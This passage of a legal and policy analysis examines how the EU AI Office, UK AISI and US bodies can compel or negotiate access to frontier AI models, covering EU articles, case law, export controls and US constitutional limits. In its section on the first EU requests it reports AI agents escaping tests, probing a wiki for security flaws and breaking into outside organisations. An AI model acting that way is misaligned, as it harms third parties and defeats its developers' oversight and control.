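| By November 2026 | UK AISI | None | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, before release | Safeguards off | Safety testing |

None of these bodies used a legal power to get access to a model. Labs granted all access voluntarily, including to European bodies. The table therefore supports Narayan's modest claim that a body without powers can get early and fairly deep access, but not his stronger suggestion that a body with powers would get less, because no body in the table has tried to use such powers.

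Listing CAISI's powers as "none" is a little misleading, because its parent department switched off two of Anthropic's models with a letter. CAISI may therefore get access to models partly because of power that another part of the government holds.

### A lab between two governments

So far no government has ordered a lab to hand over a model that another government forbade it to share. Britain has no power to give such an order, and by early November the AI Office's known steps were written questions to the labs, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the June order and the AI Office's powers could easily conflict.

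Suppose the AI Office orders an American lab to let its evaluators test a model, and the US Commerce Department forbids the lab to give any foreigner access. The lab cannot solve this by flying the evaluators to California, because an order like the one in June covers foreigners inside the United States too. It could apply for an export licence and ask Brussels to wait. If Washington says no, the lab has three choices:

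- It can refuse Brussels and pay the European penalty, *E*.
- It can obey Brussels and face the American penalty, *U*.
- It can keep the model out of Europe and lose the business there, *M*, assuming that the European duty applies only to models on sale in Europe.

A lab that considers only its own costs picks the option that costs it least. If the European fine (*E*) were €300 million, the American consequences (*U*) cost €5 billion, and a year without European customers (*M*) cost €1 billion, the lab would refuse the EU's demand and pay the fine. If the EU raised the fine to €2 billion, the lab would leave the European market instead. No larger fine would get the evaluators in, because leaving would still cost less than defying Washington. The demand would succeed only if both *E* and *M* were larger than *U*, which is unlikely for a company with its staff, computers and biggest customers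 in America.

European power could still help indirectly. The more a lab stands to lose in Europe, the harder it will lobby Washington for a licence. Regulators in a large market would therefore have an ally in the United States that a body with no powers and a small market would lack. Nobody knows how much such lobbying would achieve. Anthropic's chief executive attended the G7 summit in June with Trump and European leaders, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the export order, and nothing conclusive came of the meeting.

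In September the White House issued a request rather than an order. A lab that refused a European order because of that request could not claim that American law prevented it from complying, so it would have a weak excuse in a European court. A European legal duty could therefore change a lab's behaviour, as long as annoying Washington would hurt the lab less than the European fine. The lab might even welcome the duty, since it could tell the White House that it had no choice. But the White House could then replace the request with an order, as it had already shown it could.

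Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. A lab could make a similar promise to testing bodies, though a lawsuit would probably take longer than the few weeks in which a pre-release test is useful. RUSI considers a common standard for access more promising. Each lab now bargains alone, so a government can pressure them one at a time. A shared rule would make it easier for all of them to resist.

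Others want governments to settle access between themselves. The University of Surrey's researchers recommend guarantees between states in place of commercial contracts. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes suggests that such guarantees can be unreliable. It provided for sharing access to models, but two and a half years later the White House asked labs to withhold them. The agreement may have lapsed when the Trump administration remade the American institute, but a guarantee that can lapse with a change of president offers little security. India also sought assurances after the June shutdown, and its officials got the impression that the United States meant to keep access stable for countries it trusts.

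Oxford researchers propose that Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea build advanced models together so that they depend less on Washington, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). If the project worked, those countries would have a frontier model that no American order could take from them. They would still need access to American models to find out what those models could do.

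### What the comparison cannot show

Before the AI Office's powers began in August 2026, every European body that failed to get the access it wanted could, like UK AISI, only request it. One lab may have held back because it knew the powers were coming, but OpenAI knew that too and offered the same institution its model. This difference suggests that the labs' own circumstances mattered at least as much as the law.

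Too little time has passed since August to draw conclusions, and other things have changed since then. In November the AI Office announced a consortium to assess the cyber risks of advanced models, led by the consultancy Capgemini and including France's national testing laboratory, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The consortium will develop tests and run them on request. If labs let the AI Office's evaluators in next year, it may be because of the threat of a fine or because they think the office now has people worth talking to.

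The same difficulty affects the comparison between countries. UK AISI has no powers, a large specialist staff, three years of dealings with the labs and a government close to Washington. The AI Office has powers, a shorter record and a worse relationship with the Trump administration. Any of these differences could explain why UK AISI got more access. A lab's location matters as well. ENISA is testing the hacking abilities of models from Mistral, a French company, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). The American government has much less say over Mistral than over Anthropic.

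The comparison is most convincing where access changed while legal power stayed the same. That happened to UK AISI between 2024 and 2026, and again in September when Anthropic restricted a model to Americans. The most likely causes are skill and trust in the first case and American policy in the second. Legal power therefore doesn't fully explain access, though we can't tell from these cases how much access it would add or take away.

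The public record is incomplete because labs and governments announce successes and keep quiet about refusals. British ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access in September to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. When no test is reported, the lab may have refused, the government body may not have asked, or the body may have tested the model in secret.

### The observation that would settle it

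The best evidence would come from a testing body that gained power while everything else about it stayed the same. Britain could provide this evidence if Parliament gave UK AISI the right to compel access without changing its staff, budget or leadership. If labs then shared less than before, the defenders of voluntary testing would have a good case.

Even then, something else might have changed at the same time. Labs might be launching models faster, for example, and leaving less time for any tester. CAISI deals with most of the same labs and would have gained no new power, so it could serve as a comparison. Let *U*₁ and *U*₂ be the share of new frontier models that UK AISI tests before release in the year before the law and the year after, and let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be the same shares for CAISI. The effect of the law is roughly

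(*U*₂ − *U*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁).

If UK AISI's share fell from 80% to 70% while CAISI's fell from 90% to 85%, the law would account for about five percentage points of the British drop, and the other five would probably have happened anyway. The method assumes that whatever else changed affected both bodies equally. It would fail if the White House made another request to keep models from the British during the two years.

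A law might give the institute access to more models but worse access to each. Researchers would therefore need to count the models and also compare any access beyond what the law required, such as full reasoning traces.

The government's clause for its cyber bill would provide this test only if the institute held the new power. A weaker version is possible sooner in Europe, where Mistral could voluntarily let ENISA evaluate a model and then receive an order from the AI Office to do the same. The lab, the country and the distance from Washington would be the same in both cases, so the main differences would be the power and skill of the two European bodies. However, Mistral may treat its home regulator quite differently than an American lab would.

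For the British comparison, UK AISI would need to start recording now what it asks each lab for, when it asks and what it gets. The record could stay confidential until after the law passed, but nobody could reconstruct it later from what ministers tell Parliament.

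## What labs may refuse under European Union law

The AI Office has not yet compelled a lab to give it access to a model, but EU law sets out in some detail how it could. A lab can refuse very few requests about a model it has put on the European market and many more about one it has not released, although lawyers and the European Commission disagree about how many more.

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can take these steps:

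| Step | When the Commission may take it | What it can demand or impose | Time for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check compliance, or when its scientific panel makes a reasoned request | Documents and any other information it needs | The request sets a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code | The access decision sets a deadline |
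| Corrective measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, new safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Normally at least ten working days to comment first |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal at any earlier step | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings |

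The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the large-scale harm that the most capable models could do. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries such a risk, and practically every frontier model exceeds that threshold.

### Questions and documents

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that labs must keep and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). For a frontier model, this includes risk assessments, adversarial tests and records of serious incidents. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it requires and warn of the possible fine. The AI Office may first propose informal talks, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. A lab can decline these talks without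 penalty, though a formal request may follow.

A lab can also object to a request that is too vague. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demands for information from cement companies because the Commission had not clearly explained what it suspected. The court would probably expect similar precision from the AI Office.

It is less clear whether a lab must run a new experiment to answer a question. The lab must hand over results it already has, but it could argue that Article 91 does not oblige it to produce new ones. Even if it won that argument, it might gain only a few weeks, because the Commission could then demand access and run the experiment itself.

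### Access to the model

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules on access. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the model's state while they interact with it, and can have every level of access that the lab's employees have. The Commission can make the lab switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which would keep test questions secret even on the lab's own servers.

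On paper, that is deeper access than UK AISI has publicly described. A lab can still insist that the access suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, it could object to handing over weights for a test that requires only prompts. The lab may not slow the model down or impose other technical limits that seriously hinder the test.

The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. If it is checking compliance, it must also have found the lab's information insufficient. This second condition does not apply when the office is investigating systemic risk, so a lab cannot always insist on answering questions before an evaluation.

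The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. A lab can object that an expert lacks independence, perhaps because the expert worked for a rival within the past year, but the Commission decides whether to replace the expert. The Commission may well need outside experts, since only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in Agence Europe.

A lab that needs more time can ask for an extension before the deadline passes. It can also ask the EU courts to annul an access decision, but the deadline keeps running unless a judge suspends it.

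### Restriction and recall

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a lab to comply with its basic duties, add safeguards against a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require the new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Act requires only that a recall be necessary and appropriate, so a lab facing one would probably argue that a milder measure would be enough. The lab could also offer its own remedy, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

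Article 94 gives labs the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product checks. The Commission must give exact reasons for a decision, explain how to appeal it and let the lab comment beforehand. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the lab afterwards.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It may do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the lab has broken the law. This is the closest the EU comes to a power to stop a launch, but it might not survive a legal challenge. The AI Act lets the Commission write procedures for evaluations and fines, and a lab could argue that stopping a launch is a new power, not a procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of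 the Act already allows restrictions. That reply is stronger for a model already on sale than for an unreleased one.

Unlike competition investigators, officials acting under Articles 91 to 93 cannot enter a lab and take what they want. If a lab in California refuses to hand over a model, the Commission can then only fine it or impose restrictions in the European market.

### The price of refusing

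A lab faces the same maximum fine whether it refuses to answer, denies access, ignores an order or breaks one of the Act's other rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum as 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. In the earlier example of a lab caught between Brussels and Washington, a €300 million fine would be the maximum for a company with turnover of €10 billion. A €2 billion fine would require turnover of about €67 billion.

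A lab might still refuse if the documents would prove a serious breach. Let *X* be the fine for that breach, *R* the fine for refusing and *s* the chance that the Commission can prove the breach anyway. An honest answer costs the lab *X*, and a refusal costs it *R* + *sX* on average. The lab does better by answering when

*R* > (1 − *s*)*X*.

If the breach would bring a €400 million fine and the Commission has a 25% chance of proving it without the documents, the fine for refusing must exceed €300 million to deter the lab from refusing. The law allows this because the maximum fines for refusal and for the breach are equal, but the Commission would have to be willing to fine a refusal almost as heavily as the breach. Even that might not persuade a lab that expected to lose the whole European market if it answered honestly.

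Article 101, as enacted in 2024, also contains no daily penalty for a lab that keeps refusing. EU competition law and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both have one. The implementing regulation mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules on time limits but does not specify who would owe them or how much.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a lab appeals, the Court of Justice can increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it, as Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* notes.

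### Trade secrets

A lab cannot withhold its weights or training methods on the grounds that they are secret. Article 78 instead requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. A lab can therefore dispute whether the Commission needs an item and ask how the Commission will protect it.

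The protection has limits. Authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings. If the Commission accuses another company of a breach, that company's outside lawyers and technical experts may see documents on the file, under strict terms. A lab that volunteers documents for such a case automatically agrees to the possibility of this access.

The AI Office handles both testing and enforcement, and it may use what it learns from an evaluation to prove that the lab broke the law.

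### Admissions and lawyers' letters

The AI Act does not explicitly give companies a right to silence or to legal privilege, which keeps a lawyer's advice confidential. The EU courts developed limited versions of both for competition investigations, and labs will probably ask them to do the same under the Act.

The right to silence comes from *Orkem*, a 1989 case about a suspected cartel in plastics. The Commission had ordered a French chemical company to answer questions, and the company objected that this would force it to incriminate itself. The Court of Justice held that the company had to provide facts and existing documents, even if they helped prove its guilt. But the Commission could not force it to give answers that amounted to admitting an infringement, because the Commission had to prove that itself.

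A lab might therefore have to say how many agents left a test environment, what they did and when its staff noticed. It could decline to answer "Why did you fail to take adequate precautions?", because answering directly would mean admitting that the precautions were inadequate. Most evidence about AI safety consists of logs, test results and internal messages, so the right to refuse such questions would protect fairly little. It also would not let the lab refuse tests of its model, because a model's behaviour is not a statement by the company.

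The *Orkem* rule plausibly applies under the AI Act too. The court based it on the general right of defence, which also binds the Commission when it imposes other fines. However, EU legislators later included the rule in the preamble to the main regulation on competition investigations, and the AI Act has no matching passage. The Act also requires labs to report serious incidents, which could make a judge less sympathetic to a lab that stays silent. I expect the missing passage to matter less than the general principle, since the competition regulation in force at the time of *Orkem* contained no right to silence either.

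Two later disputes over company files set the rules on legal privilege. In *AM & S* (1982), the court protected letters between a company and an independent lawyer if they concerned the company's defence and the lawyer could practise in a member state. In *Akzo* (2010), it refused to protect emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer, even though the lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar. The court thought an employee could not be as independent of the company as an outside lawyer.

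Many American labs would be surprised that EU legal privilege would not protect advice from their general counsel, or from an outside firm whose lawyers can practise only in California. Copying in a lawyer would not protect a test report either, because privilege covers requests for legal advice and the advice itself, while the test results remain evidence.

Legal privilege probably carries over from competition law too. The Court of Justice has already applied it outside that field, protecting lawyers' advice under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights in two tax cases, in 2022 and 2024. Labs might use those cases to claim broader protection than *AM & S* gave, but the advice would still have to come from a lawyer the court regards as independent.

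### Models that are not on the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, given in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models that a lab uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before that point, along with models built and used solely for scientific research. These exclusions leave a serious gap in the AI Office's powers, because a lab two weeks from launch could tell the Office that it has no right to test the model yet.

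Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. The text does not clearly support this, but the Commission has some arguments:

- Article 55 tells labs to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.
- Article 52 requires a lab to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. This can happen during training.
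- In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

Labs can argue that these duties apply only to providers of general-purpose models, and that an unreleased model does not meet the definition. This argument is weaker when the new model updates one already on sale in Europe, because the Commission may treat the two as the same model.

Putting a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A preview for a few European businesses would probably count, but one for American organisations alone, such as the September release of Mythos 5.1, probably would not. A lab that can afford to lose the European sales can therefore keep a model away from the AI Office by not supplying it to customers in the EU.

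The law on internal use is even less certain. According to the Act's preamble, the duties should not apply to a lab's own model if the lab uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if this use does not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the lab's invoices fits this description, but one that writes most of the code for the lab's next product may not, because the product might depend on it. The lab could argue that customers never use the internal model and that its engineers could write the code themselves. Judges can use the preamble to interpret the Act, but it does not bind them as an article would.

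PPC Land reports that models already on the market before August 2025 are exempt from the Commission's enforcement powers until August 2027.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that the Commission endorsed in 2025 as a way for labs to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter includes some commitments that the Act does not clearly require, especially ones that apply before launch.

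Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a frontier model as part of the risk assessment before release. They may skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they cannot find suitable evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. After release, they promise to give independent evaluators free access for further research. The lab chooses the evaluators, so the Code does not give the AI Office its own right to test an unreleased model.

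Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told ECO and other journalists in November that the Act itself requires outside testing. She may have overstated the law. Article 55 requires labs to evaluate their models and test them adversarially, and the preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. A lab that has not signed the Code could argue that its own staff can do the work, if they do it well.

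Most leading Western labs signed the Code, but Meta did not, Euronews (2026) reports. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*.

Declining to sign the Code does not break the law or bring a fine, but a lab that stays out must show by other adequate means that it complies with the law. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission warned that such labs might receive more requests for information and access, because it would know less about how they work. The Commission can also take a lab's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so a lab that has made none loses a possible reason for leniency. Meta, which refused to sign, probably faces more paperwork and less predictability.

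### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, within a month of getting its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data. Those companies had neither published the summaries of training data that the Act requires nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. They were free to decline the talks, but doing so evidently did not spare them a formal request.

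Another case concerned OpenAI's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. Researchers found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had made 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a German website for software developers, between May and July. The agents used the site as a noticeboard, and some probed it for security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report. A Commission spokesman would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly enough.

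The larger dispute is about the summer's hacking incidents, in which OpenAI breached Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during tests. Both labs had told the Commission before the incidents became public, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The AI Office did not yet have the power to fine the labs when they told the Commission.

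On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the story, reports that the Commission had found their voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

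An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compared the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but it does not show that the Act grants it. The Act's duties begin when a company supplies a model commercially, and no one has supplied an escaped agent, even though it has harmed the market. The research exclusion in Article 2 does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit a break-in well.

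The Commission may have a better argument. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would fit Article 55, which covers risks from development, and the Commission would not have to claim that a model's escape counts as a launch. The argument would be strongest if a model involved was already on sale in Europe at the time, because the exclusion for testing ends when a model goes on the market.

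The labs could also object that the incidents happened before 2 August 2026, when the power to fine took effect. The underlying duties had applied for a year by then, so the Commission could reply that it was only enforcing existing law. A court would have to decide whether a fine for earlier conduct was retroactive punishment. The labs could not excuse a false answer to a request sent in the autumn this way.

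The Commission followed up on 6 November with questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models caused them and which affected Europe. Under *Orkem*, a company would have to answer factual questions like these. But that duty is of limited use if a lab has not kept track of its own agents. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

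The labs replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it fines either company, the Court of Justice could decide whether the research exclusion still protects a lab after its agent has escaped.

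## What labs may refuse in the United States and the United Kingdom

CAISI and UK AISI cannot order an evaluation, as the AI Office can, so a lab can legally refuse to show either of them an unreleased model. It is less clear whether other parts of the two governments could use existing laws to gain access to a model, or what a lab could still refuse if Congress or Parliament passed a new law.

### The executive order of June 2026

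President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had walked away from a draft in May that asked labs for 90 days of early access, according to Tom's Hardware. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework that works like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.
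2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the release to the public. If partners then had the model for another month, officials would see it about two months before the public did. However, the test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the framework.

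The order also says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A lab can therefore stay out of the framework, or take part and release its model regardless of what the testers find. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, WilmerHale expects labs to negotiate over which materials they provide and how officials handle trade secrets and weights, so a lab could let testers prompt a model but refuse to give them a copy.

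The order's denial of licensing power applies only to its section on frontier models, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used that authority to require an export licence for two Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab whose secrets leaked could not sue under it. The lab would need to rely on a contract with the government or another law, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation.

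### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but did not publish it. The Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the labs had not seen the framework's details before officials briefed companies in August, which apparently refers to the final version. Semafor also reports that the framework was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way.

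CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still secret. Neither the government nor a lab has to publish the results of a review or say whether the lab took part, so the public might never learn that a lab had refused. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and called the process productive.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Independent assessment would help catch mistakes, though a lab that disagrees with the NSA's decision can already ignore it.

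The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that labs that participate may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of simulated attacks. The order does not require labs to answer them.

### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order can bind a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president the necessary power. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and the Court would not infer the power from the president's role as commander-in-chief. A president who ordered labs to submit models for vetting would likewise have to name a law that allowed it.

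Ball and Frazier looked for such a law and found the Defense Production Act the least implausible candidate. Congress passed it in 1950 so that the government could get what it needed from industry in an emergency. Three of its parts might matter to a lab:

- **Title I** lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- **Title III** lets the government encourage production of critical goods with grants and loan guarantees.
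- **Title VII** lets officials gather information from companies, including by inspecting their records and property.

In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order labs to report the results of their safety tests. The order did not require them to hand over the models themselves. President Trump rescinded it in 2025, before the courts had settled whether it was lawful. Ball and Frazier think that compelled disclosure of a model does not clearly fall under any part of the Act, because officials normally use Title VII to find weak points in defence supply chains.

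A government that wanted the model itself might use Title I of the Defense Production Act to order access as a customer. But the Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a lab could argue that it does not supply an unreleased model. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that whether the Act allows this depends on what the government demands. An order for a model already on sale would be easier to defend than an order to hand over one still in training.

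The Act may not be available. Congress had extended most of it only until 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). After that date, an administration could use Title I or the information powers only if Congress had renewed them.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a stronger tool because it lets the Commerce Department require licences for technology with both civilian and military uses. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by private letter, effective immediately. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China when it sent one to Anthropic about its models in June 2026. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the department threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter.

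The letter's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one regulation the letter cited covers military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is a poor justification for a ban that also covered Canadians and Anthropic's foreign engineers. The letter also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security, which fits the ban better.

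The harder question is whether a lab exports anything when a foreigner types a prompt and reads the answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might try to control:

- **Weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. If a lab gives them to a foreign employee in California, the law can treat this as an export to the employee's home country. Ordinary customers never receive them.
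- **Outputs.** A model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. This could justify a ban on dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that the lab's filters don't work.
- **Access.** American export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, apparently because members doubted that it already applied.

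The Commerce Department can reply that foreign labs copy American models by training on huge numbers of their answers, a technique called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. But the export rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if that risk does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the risk of distillation should not make access to a model one either. Gizmodo reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

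A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls about a week later, so the courts may never rule on this letter. A lab that received a similar letter would find it hard to challenge, because Congress exempted these decisions from most of the ordinary law on court review of agencies' actions. The lab would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

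Export law controls who may receive a model but does not oblige a lab to let CAISI test it. The Commerce Department could still make tests a condition of an export licence, and a lab could then refuse them only if it was willing and able to do without foreign customers.

Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should write a proper framework if the government wants to switch models on and off. Anthropic's chief executive had made a similar proposal days before the letter arrived, when he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism.

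### If Congress compelled access

Congress could almost certainly require labs that sell models across the country to submit them for testing, because the Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce. A lab would have a better chance of success if it challenged how the government used that power, drawing on the law of searches, property and speech.

#### Searches and warrants

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm refused to let a safety inspector into its working areas without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, but it made such warrants easy to get. An inspector doesn't need to suspect a violation and can instead show that officials chose the firm under a neutral inspection plan.

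The US Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police without a warrant had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen cars. The Court upheld the inspection because the state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, warrantless inspections were necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute limited when, where and what officers could inspect.

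In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court read that exception narrowly. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand and punished those that refused. The Court struck the rule down because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker before being punished. It also noted that it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards.

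These cases establish that a lab outside the exception can demand a warrant before officials enter, and a chance to object before the government punishes it for withholding records. These rights offer limited protection, because Congress could order labs to supply a model much as a subpoena orders them to supply documents, and courts enforce subpoenas that are relevant, specific and not too burdensome. A lab could use the hearing to narrow a vague demand, such as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's requirement to supply whatever the government's evaluation programme needs. But the lab would probably gain only a few weeks and some limits on the test before it had to comply.

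Whether frontier AI could become a closely regulated industry is conjecture. There is little AI law so far, and the Supreme Court has recognized few such industries. However, in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court rejected the idea that only long-regulated industries could qualify. It reasoned that the government could otherwise never inspect new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. A court might extend that reasoning to labs once Congress had built a detailed licensing system, but probably not if Congress had passed only a first testing law.

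#### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company objected when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to disclose its pesticide research and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but the outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

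- From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret. If the agency broke the guarantee, it could owe compensation.
- After 1978, the law warned companies that the agency might use or disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway had accepted this as the price of selling pesticides.

A lab can't withhold its weights merely because they are secret. If the government promised to protect them and then published them, the lab could claim compensation, perhaps billions of dollars. The usual remedy is money, so the claim would not normally stop a test beforehand. Officials who tested a copy securely and then deleted it would have a good argument that they had taken nothing.

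It is less certain that Congress could demand weights without promising confidentiality. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for it and argued that they accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court refused to treat the right to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A lab would argue that its model is an ordinary product too. The government would respond that a model, unlike raisins, can be dangerous, for example if it can break into a hospital's computers.

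#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but only weakly when the speech is factual. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Courts generally uphold such requirements if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. Some lower courts also accept other public purposes.

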